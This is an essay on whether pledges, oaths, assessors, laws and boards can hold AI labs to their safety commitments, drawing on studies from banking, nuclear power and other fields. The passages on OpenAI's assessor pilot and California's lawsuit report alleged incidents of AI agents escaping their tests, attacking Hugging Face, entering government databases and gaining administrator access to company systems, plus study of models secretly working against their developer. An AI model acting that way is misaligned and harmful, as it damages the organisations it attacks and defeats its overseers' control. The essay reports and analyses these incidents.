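Reminding people of a moral code seems to do even less than asking them to promise something. A well-known 2008 experiment found that students cheated less on number puzzles after trying to recall the Ten Commandments than after recalling ten books they had read. *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* (Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 19 laboratories that repeated the procedure with 4,674 people. Those who recalled the commandments claimed to have solved 0.11 more puzzles than those who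 recalled books, the opposite of the original result. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which leaves almost no room for a useful reduction in cheating. A list of values on an office wall is more like this reminder than an oath, because people who see it don't promise anything.

An oath may be much more effective if other people know about it. In *Why do oaths work?*, Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023) ran a game in which a financial adviser could see the quality of an investment and an investor could not. Advisers earned money whenever the investor bought, whether or not the investment succeeded. Without an oath, about 10% of advisers always told the truth. When advisers swore to be truthful but investors didn't know about the oath, about 40% did. When investors also knew, about 75% did.

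Fear of exposure can't explain all of this. Investors could not detect some lies, yet the share of advisers who told such lies fell from 87% without an oath to 23% with a public one. Partners also changed each round, so an investor could not punish a particular adviser later. The oath must have worked mainly through m, which includes discomfort about how others would see a broken promise. Kingsuwankul and colleagues studied a laboratory game with small stakes, but the finding suggests that an AI lab would get more from a pledge that staff make in front of one another than from one they sign alone.

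The effect of a symbolic commitment also depends on what people feel uneasy about. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the chance to sign an oath reduced the share of dishonest messages from 56% to 41%, although the statistical evidence for the overall drop was weak. The oath had much more effect on lies that benefited the liar at somebody else's expense than on lies that benefited both people. Staff at an AI lab who cut a safety test to beat a less careful rival may believe they are helping everybody. If the result carries over, an oath would restrain them much less than it would restrain somebody who cut the test for a bonus.

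### The Dutch bankers' oath

In 2013, after the banking crisis, the Netherlands began requiring senior managers in finance to swear an oath. It extended the requirement to all bank employees in 2015. The oath includes a promise to make the customer's interests central.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, tested whether reminding bankers of their oath improved their advice. They sent professional auditors, posing as customers, to 201 branches of two large banks. Each auditor claimed to want to buy a car for €8,000 and to have €12,000 in savings. Using the savings was better for the customer, because a loan would cost more in interest and fees. Advisers still favoured the loan in 46.3% of ordinary visits. When auditors began by asking what the bankers' oath was for, the figure fell to 29.9%.

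Auditors who instead asked how the bank protected its customers' interests saw no such improvement, so the oath seems to have had some effect beyond the idea it contains. But the result is imprecise. If the three groups of branches were equal in size, the percentages correspond to 31 and 20 of 67 branches, and the true difference could be anything from almost nothing to about 33 percentage points.

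It is also unclear whether the question raised m or q. It may have appealed to the adviser's conscience, which would raise m. Or the adviser may have thought that a customer who knew about the oath was more likely to complain, which would raise q. The Dutch oath is backed by disciplinary proceedings, so a complaint could have serious consequences. A lab that copied the oath without the proceedings might get a smaller effect.

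Every adviser in the study had already sworn the oath, so the study can't show what the oath itself achieved. But swearing it was not enough to stop almost half of them from putting the loan first when nobody mentioned the oath. *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (DutchNews, 2016) describes another study, in which two researchers interviewed 800 bankers and found that two-thirds of those who swear the oath don't feel bound by it. Many customers are in no position to remind them, because almost half of the 198 Dutch residents whom Kingsuwankul and colleagues surveyed either didn't know that the oath existed or thought it unlikely to exist.

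Officials appear to overrate this sort of measure. Weitzel and Kirchler asked 122 Dutch experts in financial regulation and policy to predict the results. The experts expected both kinds of reminder to work and overestimated their effects. People who design safety pledges for AI companies may be making the same mistake.

### What newcomers learn, and what dissenters can quote

The third premise is that people learn norms from conduct. Kingsuwankul and colleagues tested a version of it with two further groups of investors. They told one group about the oath but paired its members with advisers who mostly lied, and these investors soon behaved much like those whose advisers had taken no oath. The other group didn't know about the oath but met mostly honest advisers, and by the end they invested about as much as investors who had known about the oath from the start. Experience determined trust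 in both groups, and knowing about the oath made little lasting difference.

Conduct probably matters even more to new employees than to investors in a short game, because new employees have months to watch their colleagues and careers that depend on fitting in. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales found that a listed company's performance was related to how its employees rated their managers, but not to the values it proclaimed. A recruit who reads that safety comes first and then watches a manager cancel a test to meet a deadline learns that the deadline takes priority.

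But the recruit has also learned that the company broke a commitment, which she could not have known if it had never stated one. This is the best objection to the third premise. A written standard lets somebody who dislikes what is happening call it a breach, and it is much easier to accuse colleagues of breaking a promise than to persuade them of a new principle. NASA's design standard for the shuttle's seals didn't stop managers from accepting burned ones, but it gave engineers something to cite. Employees who can cite such a standard are more likely to object, and more objections make exposure more likely.

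How useful a commitment is to dissenters depends on how specific it is. "We develop AI responsibly" does not help an engineer who wants a delay, because the manager who wants to release can also claim to be acting responsibly. "We will not release a model that has failed this test" is worth quoting because it rules out a particular release. For the same reason, it could be very expensive to keep, though it is just as easy to write. So a symbolic commitment that gives dissenters real leverage is no longer cheap in the sense of the second premise.

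A pledge's leverage also depends on what happened when people invoked it before. If a dissenter quotes it and the company changes its plans, everyone who hears about it learns that the pledge counts. Colleagues who see dissenters quote it several times and lose learn to treat it as meaningless, and it may then do more harm than having no pledge.

### The claim that survives

Symbolic commitments can have an effect even when they are easy to make. Some oaths make people more honest, public ones may do so by a large margin, and a shared statement can reveal agreement that people had kept to themselves. These effects can be enough to sustain a norm that the company is already close to keeping. If c is 100 and the right-hand side of the condition is 95, an oath that adds 5 is enough.

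Competition tends to widen that gap. The experiments tested people with modest temptations within minutes of the oath, whereas a lab's managers may have to give up billions of dollars when nobody has thought about the pledge for a year. In studies that followed companies for longer, such as those of Responsible Care and the Clean Air Act, commitments without outside scrutiny did little to improve the members or facilities that most needed it.

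Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand and upheld a few words in its terms of use despite severe pressure. The dispute was public, so its staff and customers would have found out if it had given way. This explains the apparent counterexample, because a company can keep a norm when q is close to 1, even if c is very high. Anthropic's safety tests take place in private, so a pledge to carry them out thoroughly has much less protection.

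The sceptics' conclusion therefore holds in a narrower form. Symbolic commitments that cost a company little cannot by themselves sustain a norm that is expensive to follow and easy to break unseen. They can keep a norm going for a while among people who already believe in it, and they can make inspection more effective by stating what inspectors should look for. A company that kept an expensive, unobserved norm through years of hard competition, with only symbolic commitments to support it, would be a counterexample. None of these studies found one, though outsiders would find such a company very hard to identify.

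## What can hold a company to its word

A company gives up almost nothing when it makes a pledge, but breaking the pledge can become damaging later. Critics may start to quote it, a legislature may make it binding, or the company may give someone the power to hold the company to it. In terms of the cost condition, these changes make a breach more likely to be exposed or increase the penalty for it.

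### Aspirational talk

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), a paper on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen defended some gaps between a company's words and its conduct. They argued that stating ideals a company has not yet reached, which they called "aspirational talk", can help the company reach them. Managers who announce an ideal give employees and critics a standard to quote, and may talk themselves into believing in it. If outsiders punished every gap, companies would learn to promise only what they already do.

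Patrick Haack, Dennis Schoeneborn and Christopher Wickert described something like this among banks in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012). Ten banks launched the Equator Principles in June 2003, after campaigners criticised them for financing destructive dams, mines and pipelines. Signatories promise to assess the social and environmental risks of large projects before lending. No regulator enforces the promise, and critics suspected that many banks had signed for show.

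In rough outline, a bank signs because signing demands little and its rivals have signed, then tells the public that it lends responsibly. Campaigners pick a project the bank is financing and ask how it fits the principles. To answer, the bank needs specialists who can assess projects and records of what they found. Once it has both, campaigners can ask harder questions, and the bank can't abandon the principles without embarrassment. Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert call the bank's predicament "moral entrapment" and the gradual investment that follows "creeping commitment."

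The banks did tighten their rules in 2006, when they lowered the minimum cost of the projects covered from $50 million to $10 million and began to require public reports every year. But stricter rules don't necessarily lead to better loans. The research also relied heavily on accounts of the principles from people in the field, who may have remembered a messy history as steady progress.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline is a good test of the principles because many of its lenders had signed them. The Standing Rock Sioux, a Native American tribe, opposed the route. For projects in the United States, the principles largely treated compliance with American law as sufficient, so a bank could follow them and still finance the pipeline. Campaigners cited the banks' signatures when criticizing them, and in 2017 several banks sold their shares of the loan. The signatories strengthened their rules on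 Indigenous peoples after the pipeline had opened.

The organisation theorist Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that a promise to act may satisfy the people demanding action and so reduce the pressure to follow through. A lab that promises outside inspection during a scandal might avoid a law that would have required it. By the time the promise falls due, the public may no longer be paying attention.

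Whether talk leads to action probably depends on whether critics can keep using the company's words against it. *Vicious and Virtuous Circles of Aspirational Talk* (Peter Winkler, Michael Etter and Itziar Castelló, 2020) makes a similar argument, contrasting companies that use talk to persuade themselves with those that let others contest it. Campaigners could see a pipeline and find out who was paying for it, but they can't see a lab's safety tests. A pledge to give outsiders access is therefore especially valuable, because it would make the lab's other pledges easier to check.

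### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working inside a lab with access to its internal models, data and staff. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access".

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, it also let three outside researchers investigate on site, at first for two days and eventually for six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The researchers had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. With a longer stay, they could have checked more of the material themselves.

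On 16 November OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. The table is based on thezvi's and Mother Jones's descriptions of the pilot's terms. A reinforcement learning run is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may speak to |
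| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests missed | A single run; a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

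This is substantial access by the industry's past standards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on their task. The list includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and copies of models saved during training. METR will set its own priorities within the chosen run. Apollo will test whether training rewarded subversion and whether models have already attempted it during internal use, which are questions OpenAI might prefer to answer itself.

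But these assessors have much less access than an employee does. In the NPR report *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who isn't on the list and wants to report a skipped test to Apollo would therefore have to do so with OpenAI's knowledge.

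Apollo's rules on publication are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it supports Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an employee can be wrong about what happened on another team. But assessors need staff testimony most when there are no records to support it, and in those cases the rule can keep them from publishing it.

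Employees may also hesitate to talk at all. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration on safety. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argued that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI employees speak out about wrongdoing, so he is not neutral, and the dismissals may have been justified. But even justified dismissals could discourage others from speaking freely to an assessor.

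One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

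Balesni used Altman's words the way campaigners had used the Equator Principles, but the auditors did not get what he thought they were owed. Moral entrapment requires someone who can keep embarrassing the company, and a dismissed employee can do this only from outside, with no new information.

OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and they have a process for getting OpenAI's statement on things they learn informally. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, and security is a fair reason to restrict some systems, but neither is a good reason to stop assessors from approaching staff freely, since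 employees don't need new access to discuss secrets they already know.

The pilot therefore falls short of the pledge, but OpenAI could still fulfil it. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with information about how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has also provisionally agreed to have METR carry out a broader assessment of its monitoring. If these assessments go ahead with wider access to staff, the critics will have been premature, but Korbak's interpretation will look more plausible if they are scaled back or delayed.

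A company that makes a second, weaker promise can choose to be judged by that one instead of the first. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with no legal force. They promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its pilot as support for its commitments under the accord, and thezvi noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. The pilot plausibly satisfies the accord, which does not require employee-like access.

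### What Anthropic did

Anthropic carried out its own pledge more fully. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access. It used assessors because it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Assessors could see this information and publish their conclusions.

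CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

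These terms apply only to METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing what Anthropic's risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, is in that tier. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what assessors could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, so METR's generous terms are partly a result of its bargaining as well as of the original promise.

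The first result of METR's employee-like access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed the redactions and listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it couldn't discuss.

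Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Withholding that information could protect Anthropic's profits, and it could also serve safety by not accelerating a race between developers. Readers can't tell which motive mattered more. They have to trust METR's judgement, and METR needs Anthropic's goodwill to keep its access.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which government inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. The daily work is similar, but a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave, while Anthropic and OpenAI choose their assessors. Experts quoted by Reuters see this as a threat to independence. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But an assessor that might receive a purchase offer from an AI company also has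 a reason to stay on good terms with it. For example, according to a report relayed by thezvi, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined.

METR's presence at both companies may prove useful because it can compare how much access each one gives it. A company that gives less will find it harder to claim that it can't give more. But no assessor at either company can stop a release. The most an assessor can do is tell the public that something is wrong, or that the company prevented it from finding out.

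### California's SB 53

Law can make a company's promise binding. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The framework must describe how the company will prevent catastrophic risks, which the law defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report certain dangers.

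SB 53 lets each company decide most of what its framework says. A lab that skips a test breaks the law if it promised to run that test before each release, but probably not otherwise. The state can thus enforce technical rules that it would have struggled to write. But the strictest promises carry the most legal risk, so a cautious lawyer would advise a lab to promise less or to use vaguer terms.

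A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and explains the change. Anthropic withdrew most of its promise to pause in the second month after SB 53 took effect. It gave other reasons, and the timing alone is weak evidence that the law played a part. But the law had made breaking such a promise illegal rather than just embarrassing, which gave any company with a demanding framework a new reason to revise it.

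The first public dispute under the law began in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disputed the claim. The disagreement was over whether the framework required extra protection against misbehaviour by every model with that rating, or only by those that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI, which had written the framework and was the first to interpret it, preferred the second reading.

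Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Developers must publish a framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum is less than a day's revenue even for the smallest of them. The law does not require the state's approval before a release, and the fine would rarely outweigh the profit from releasing early. The law probably deters companies more by making breaches easier to discover and by allowing critics to call a company a lawbreaker.

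Holding a company to its word also depends on somebody noticing when it breaks a commitment. thezvi observes that none of OpenAI's four assessors has the task of checking whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A framework could be legally binding, and an outside team could be working in the building, without anyone independent checking whether staff follow the framework.

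### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its pilot, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. The state relied on laws older than SB 53. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint alleges a public nuisance and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. No court has tested the allegations.

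Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, but that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. It says the attack on Hugging Face was one of at least 80 cyber incidents and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents that many times during testing. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* also reports allegations that agents entered foreign government databases containing health information and gained administrator-level access to some of OpenAI's own critical systems.

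In L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta also calls the attack the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". A count of incidents can't establish this alleged cause, since a long list may also reflect careful record-keeping. Better evidence would be messages showing that staff warned of a particular flaw and managers went ahead to save time. The suit may uncover such messages, although the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its earlier demands with little more than public material and redacted correspondence.

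OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the misbehaviour. It had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major lab had identified, and that the company would keep working with the attorney general.

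He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations. Bonta said in September that he was examining Anthropic as well, so other suits may follow. But if OpenAI told the public that its tests were under constant oversight when they weren't, other labs' loss of control over their models is no defence to that part of the complaint.

The consumer protection part of the case matters most for promises that are easy to make, because a published assurance about safety can become evidence of deception years later. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, as well as payment for its violations. If the state wins, other labs will have to check their reassuring statements against their practice or stop making them.

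The suit could discourage companies from disclosing incidents. According to the state, the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own admissions. In September the company had published a policy of disclosing incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. If a long list of disclosures leads to a lawsuit, OpenAI's rivals may look less hard for incidents of their own. A court could limit this harm by penalising false assurances and inadequate safeguards rather than the number of incidents a company reports.

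### Boards that can overrule a chief executive

A company's directors can stop an unsafe practice in an afternoon, while a judge may take years, but the directors have to know about the practice and the company has to obey them. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI's board had trouble staying informed and getting the company to obey it.

Helen Toner was on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI when ChatGPT was released, but she told SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that she learned of the release from Twitter. Directors can't stop a release they don't know about. She said the board dismissed Altman a year later because it could no longer trust him and was not getting the information it needed to make sure the company did the right thing.

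Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony was under oath, but it concerns one model and one conversation. A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. The two accounts are compatible, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told.

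The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but the staff's threat to leave soon reversed the decision. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that Murati, who had helped to bring him back, said in 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart without his return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind blew without realising that she *was* the wind. Her remark implies that the outcome depended as much on executives whom staff would follow as on the directors' votes. Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 and quickly reinstated him, and Mint's column *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up* argues that the board lost credibility just as fast.

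If a board's only power is to dismiss the chief executive, using it will do too much damage to be worthwhile in most disputes. The power to delay one model is much easier to use, because staff have less reason to revolt and investors lose less. OpenAI's restructuring made some progress in this direction. The company needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had authority to review changes to the charity. According to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*, OpenAI dropped a plan to free the business from the charity's control in May 2025, after discussions with both offices. It then proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, which must consider its mission as well as its shareholders.

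The officials accepted this in October 2025 in return for binding commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The terms published by Delaware's attorney general place this Safety and Security Committee under the charity's board and let it halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee therefore has full stop authority, under an agreement the state can enforce.

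It is less clear whether the committee has used this power. The most obvious possible case is the halt of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but the committee's part in that decision is unknown. The committee also existed throughout the months when OpenAI's agents were escaping from their tests, but a power over releases does little about dangers that arise during training and testing.

A new director who joined the committee that month wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify. A coalition of more than 50 labour, charitable and civic groups doubts that the 2025 agreement was strong enough. In Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026),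 it cited evidence from Musk's lawsuit and asked Bonta to revisit the agreement.

Anthropic relies on a different structure, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the directors, and eventually a majority. Investors therefore can't simply replace a board that makes an expensive decision for the sake of safety. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

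The trust has used its power to appoint directors, but this gives it only indirect influence over a release. Trustees who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the board or replace enough directors to change its decision, and the model might be on sale before they finished. Under version 2.2 of the safety policy, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could object to the withdrawal of the promise to pause but could not veto it.

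Trustees and directors share the weakness that Toner described, because most of what they know about the company comes from the people they oversee. She told SRF that companies should disclose how they make decisions and let independent auditors check whether they do what they claim. An assessor who can read internal messages and speak to any employee could tell a board about a skipped test before the release. Anthropic's trust already has the power to approve the company's outside reviewers. If those reviewers also reported directly to the trust, the trustees would have a source of information that the chief executive doesn't control.

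## Costly safety routines and how they decay

Assessors and directors can hold a lab to its commitments only if people inside it run the tests and keep the records. This work takes staff time, computing power and sometimes delays releases, so managers under commercial pressure have a reason to cut it. But these demands may also help a safety norm last. A company that doesn't care about safety is less willing to make these sacrifices. Newcomers who take part in a demanding routine see what their colleagues take seriously. And if a routine has its own staff and budget, somebody will object when a manager proposes to drop it. Researchers have found some evidence for each of these effects outside AI.

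### Costly requirements in communes

Members of a commune share what they produce, so somebody who does little work can still eat. Strict rules may keep such people out, by the same logic that makes expensive outside testing a signal of a careful lab. Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested this idea in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), using records of 83 American communes from the nineteenth century. They compared how long each commune survived with how many requirements it imposed, such as giving up meat, alcohol or contact with outsiders. Religious communes with more requirements lasted longer, but the number of requirements made no detectable difference among secular communes.

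Sosis has suggested that sacredness explains the contrast between religious and secular communes. A believer who gives up coffee because God requires it doesn't ask whether the rule works, but a member of a socialist commune can ask how giving up coffee promotes equality. Other explanations are possible. The religious communes imposed more than twice as many requirements on average, so the secular ones may have varied too little to reveal an effect. Communes that lasted for decades also had more time to add rules and leave records of them.

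Safety routines at AI labs resemble the rules of secular communes, because engineers will rightly ask what a test is for. Expense is therefore unlikely to sustain a routine that staff think is useless. Commune members also made the sacrifices themselves, while a lab's shareholders pay for most of its testing. An expensive routine may show outsiders that the company is sincere, but it won't put off recruits who don't care about safety.

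### Learning by practice on aircraft carriers

Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Because sailors and officers rotated constantly, many people on deck were always new to their jobs. The researchers argued that this turnover could make the ship safer, because the crew never stopped training and experienced sailors had to keep explaining procedures they might otherwise have followed without thinking.

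Even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's deck had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, and nobody punished a sailor who stopped them by mistake. In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld retell the story of a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders sent airborne aircraft to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony. The ceremony cost almost nothing, but everybody on the ship knew the praise was serious because it followed an expensive interruption.

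Aircraft carrier crews are an imperfect model for an AI company because they don't lose customers to faster competitors. They also launch and land aircraft many times a day, whereas a lab may start only a few of its largest training runs in a year. A lab's staff would need drills to get comparable practice at stopping a run.

### Giving somebody the job

In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared assigned responsibility with training as ways to increase diversity in management. They tracked the proportions of white women, Black women and Black men among managers at 708 American workplaces between 1971 and 2002, before and after each workplace adopted a diversity programme.

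Workplaces that made somebody responsible, through a committee, specialist staff or a plan with goals, made the broadest gains in diversity. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did the least, though both worked better where somebody was also responsible. This is probably because a training session ends after an afternoon, while a person with the job keeps checking the numbers and asking why they haven't changed. Companies that appointed such people may already have been more determined to change, although following each workplace over time partly controls for this.

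If the finding about diversity programs carries over to AI, a lab benefits more from employing a few people to make sure safety tests happen than from training all its staff in safety. But diversity committees could judge their work by a yearly count of managers, while a safety team has no equally simple measure and so can fail for longer without knowing it.

### Inspection by rivals' staff in nuclear power

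After the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Another serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all, which is why Joseph Rees titled his book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO sends teams, including staff borrowed from other utilities, to spend about two weeks at a plant and grade it. It presents the grades to the utilities' chief executives at a private meeting, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

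INPO's routine has all the benefits that an expensive routine might bring. Visiting engineers learn by inspecting another utility's plant, a permanent staff has a stake in keeping the visits going, and a utility that neglects safety finds them unpleasant. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the following decade, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules in that period, so we can't credit INPO with the whole decline.

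INPO also needed the regulator's help. It repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's pressure on the company's board helped to force out the company's leaders only after the shutdown.

Most utilities had local monopolies at the time, so they could show one another their problems without losing customers. Oil companies compete with one another. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, a presidential commission urged them to copy INPO, though it recognised that they would worry about trade secrets. It wanted the new body kept apart from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry set it up inside the Institute. AI labs compete at least as hard, but they also share some risk, because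 a disaster at one could bring restrictions on all of them.

### Four routines in an AI lab

A lab can reserve computing power for safety research, test models before release, monitor them while they run, and require a written safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long written safety cases.

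All four routines need someone with the authority to act on the results. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) compares the arrangements at three labs. At Google DeepMind, internal councils decide whether to approve the response to a serious test result. Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets leadership reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions.

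### The Superalignment team's 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise to reserve computing power. In July 2023 it created the Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the next four years.

OpenAI's promise was expensive but vague about timing. The company published no schedule, so its managers could postpone the spending without openly breaking their word. The words "to date" also tied the amount to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If its computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 5% of the total by 2025 and 1.25% by 2027.

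Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. Its sources also said that OpenAI's leaders had never made clear how they would calculate the 20%.

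Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. The company said it would integrate the team's work across its research. A reasonable argument for this is that researchers who work beside the people training a model may influence it more than a separate group can. But nobody was left whose job was to collect the 20%. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's results suggest that a commitment nobody is responsible for will weaken even if managers still believe in it.

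A safety team that has to request its promised share of chips can also lose it without anybody deciding to break the promise. Each refusal may look sensible if a product needs the chips that week, but after fifty such weeks the team has received almost none of its share.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, Cristina Criddle reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had also cut the time for safety tests. She wrote that testers had six months to examine GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but that some had less than a week for the o3 model. People familiar with the tests attributed the pressure to competition. Some also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released.

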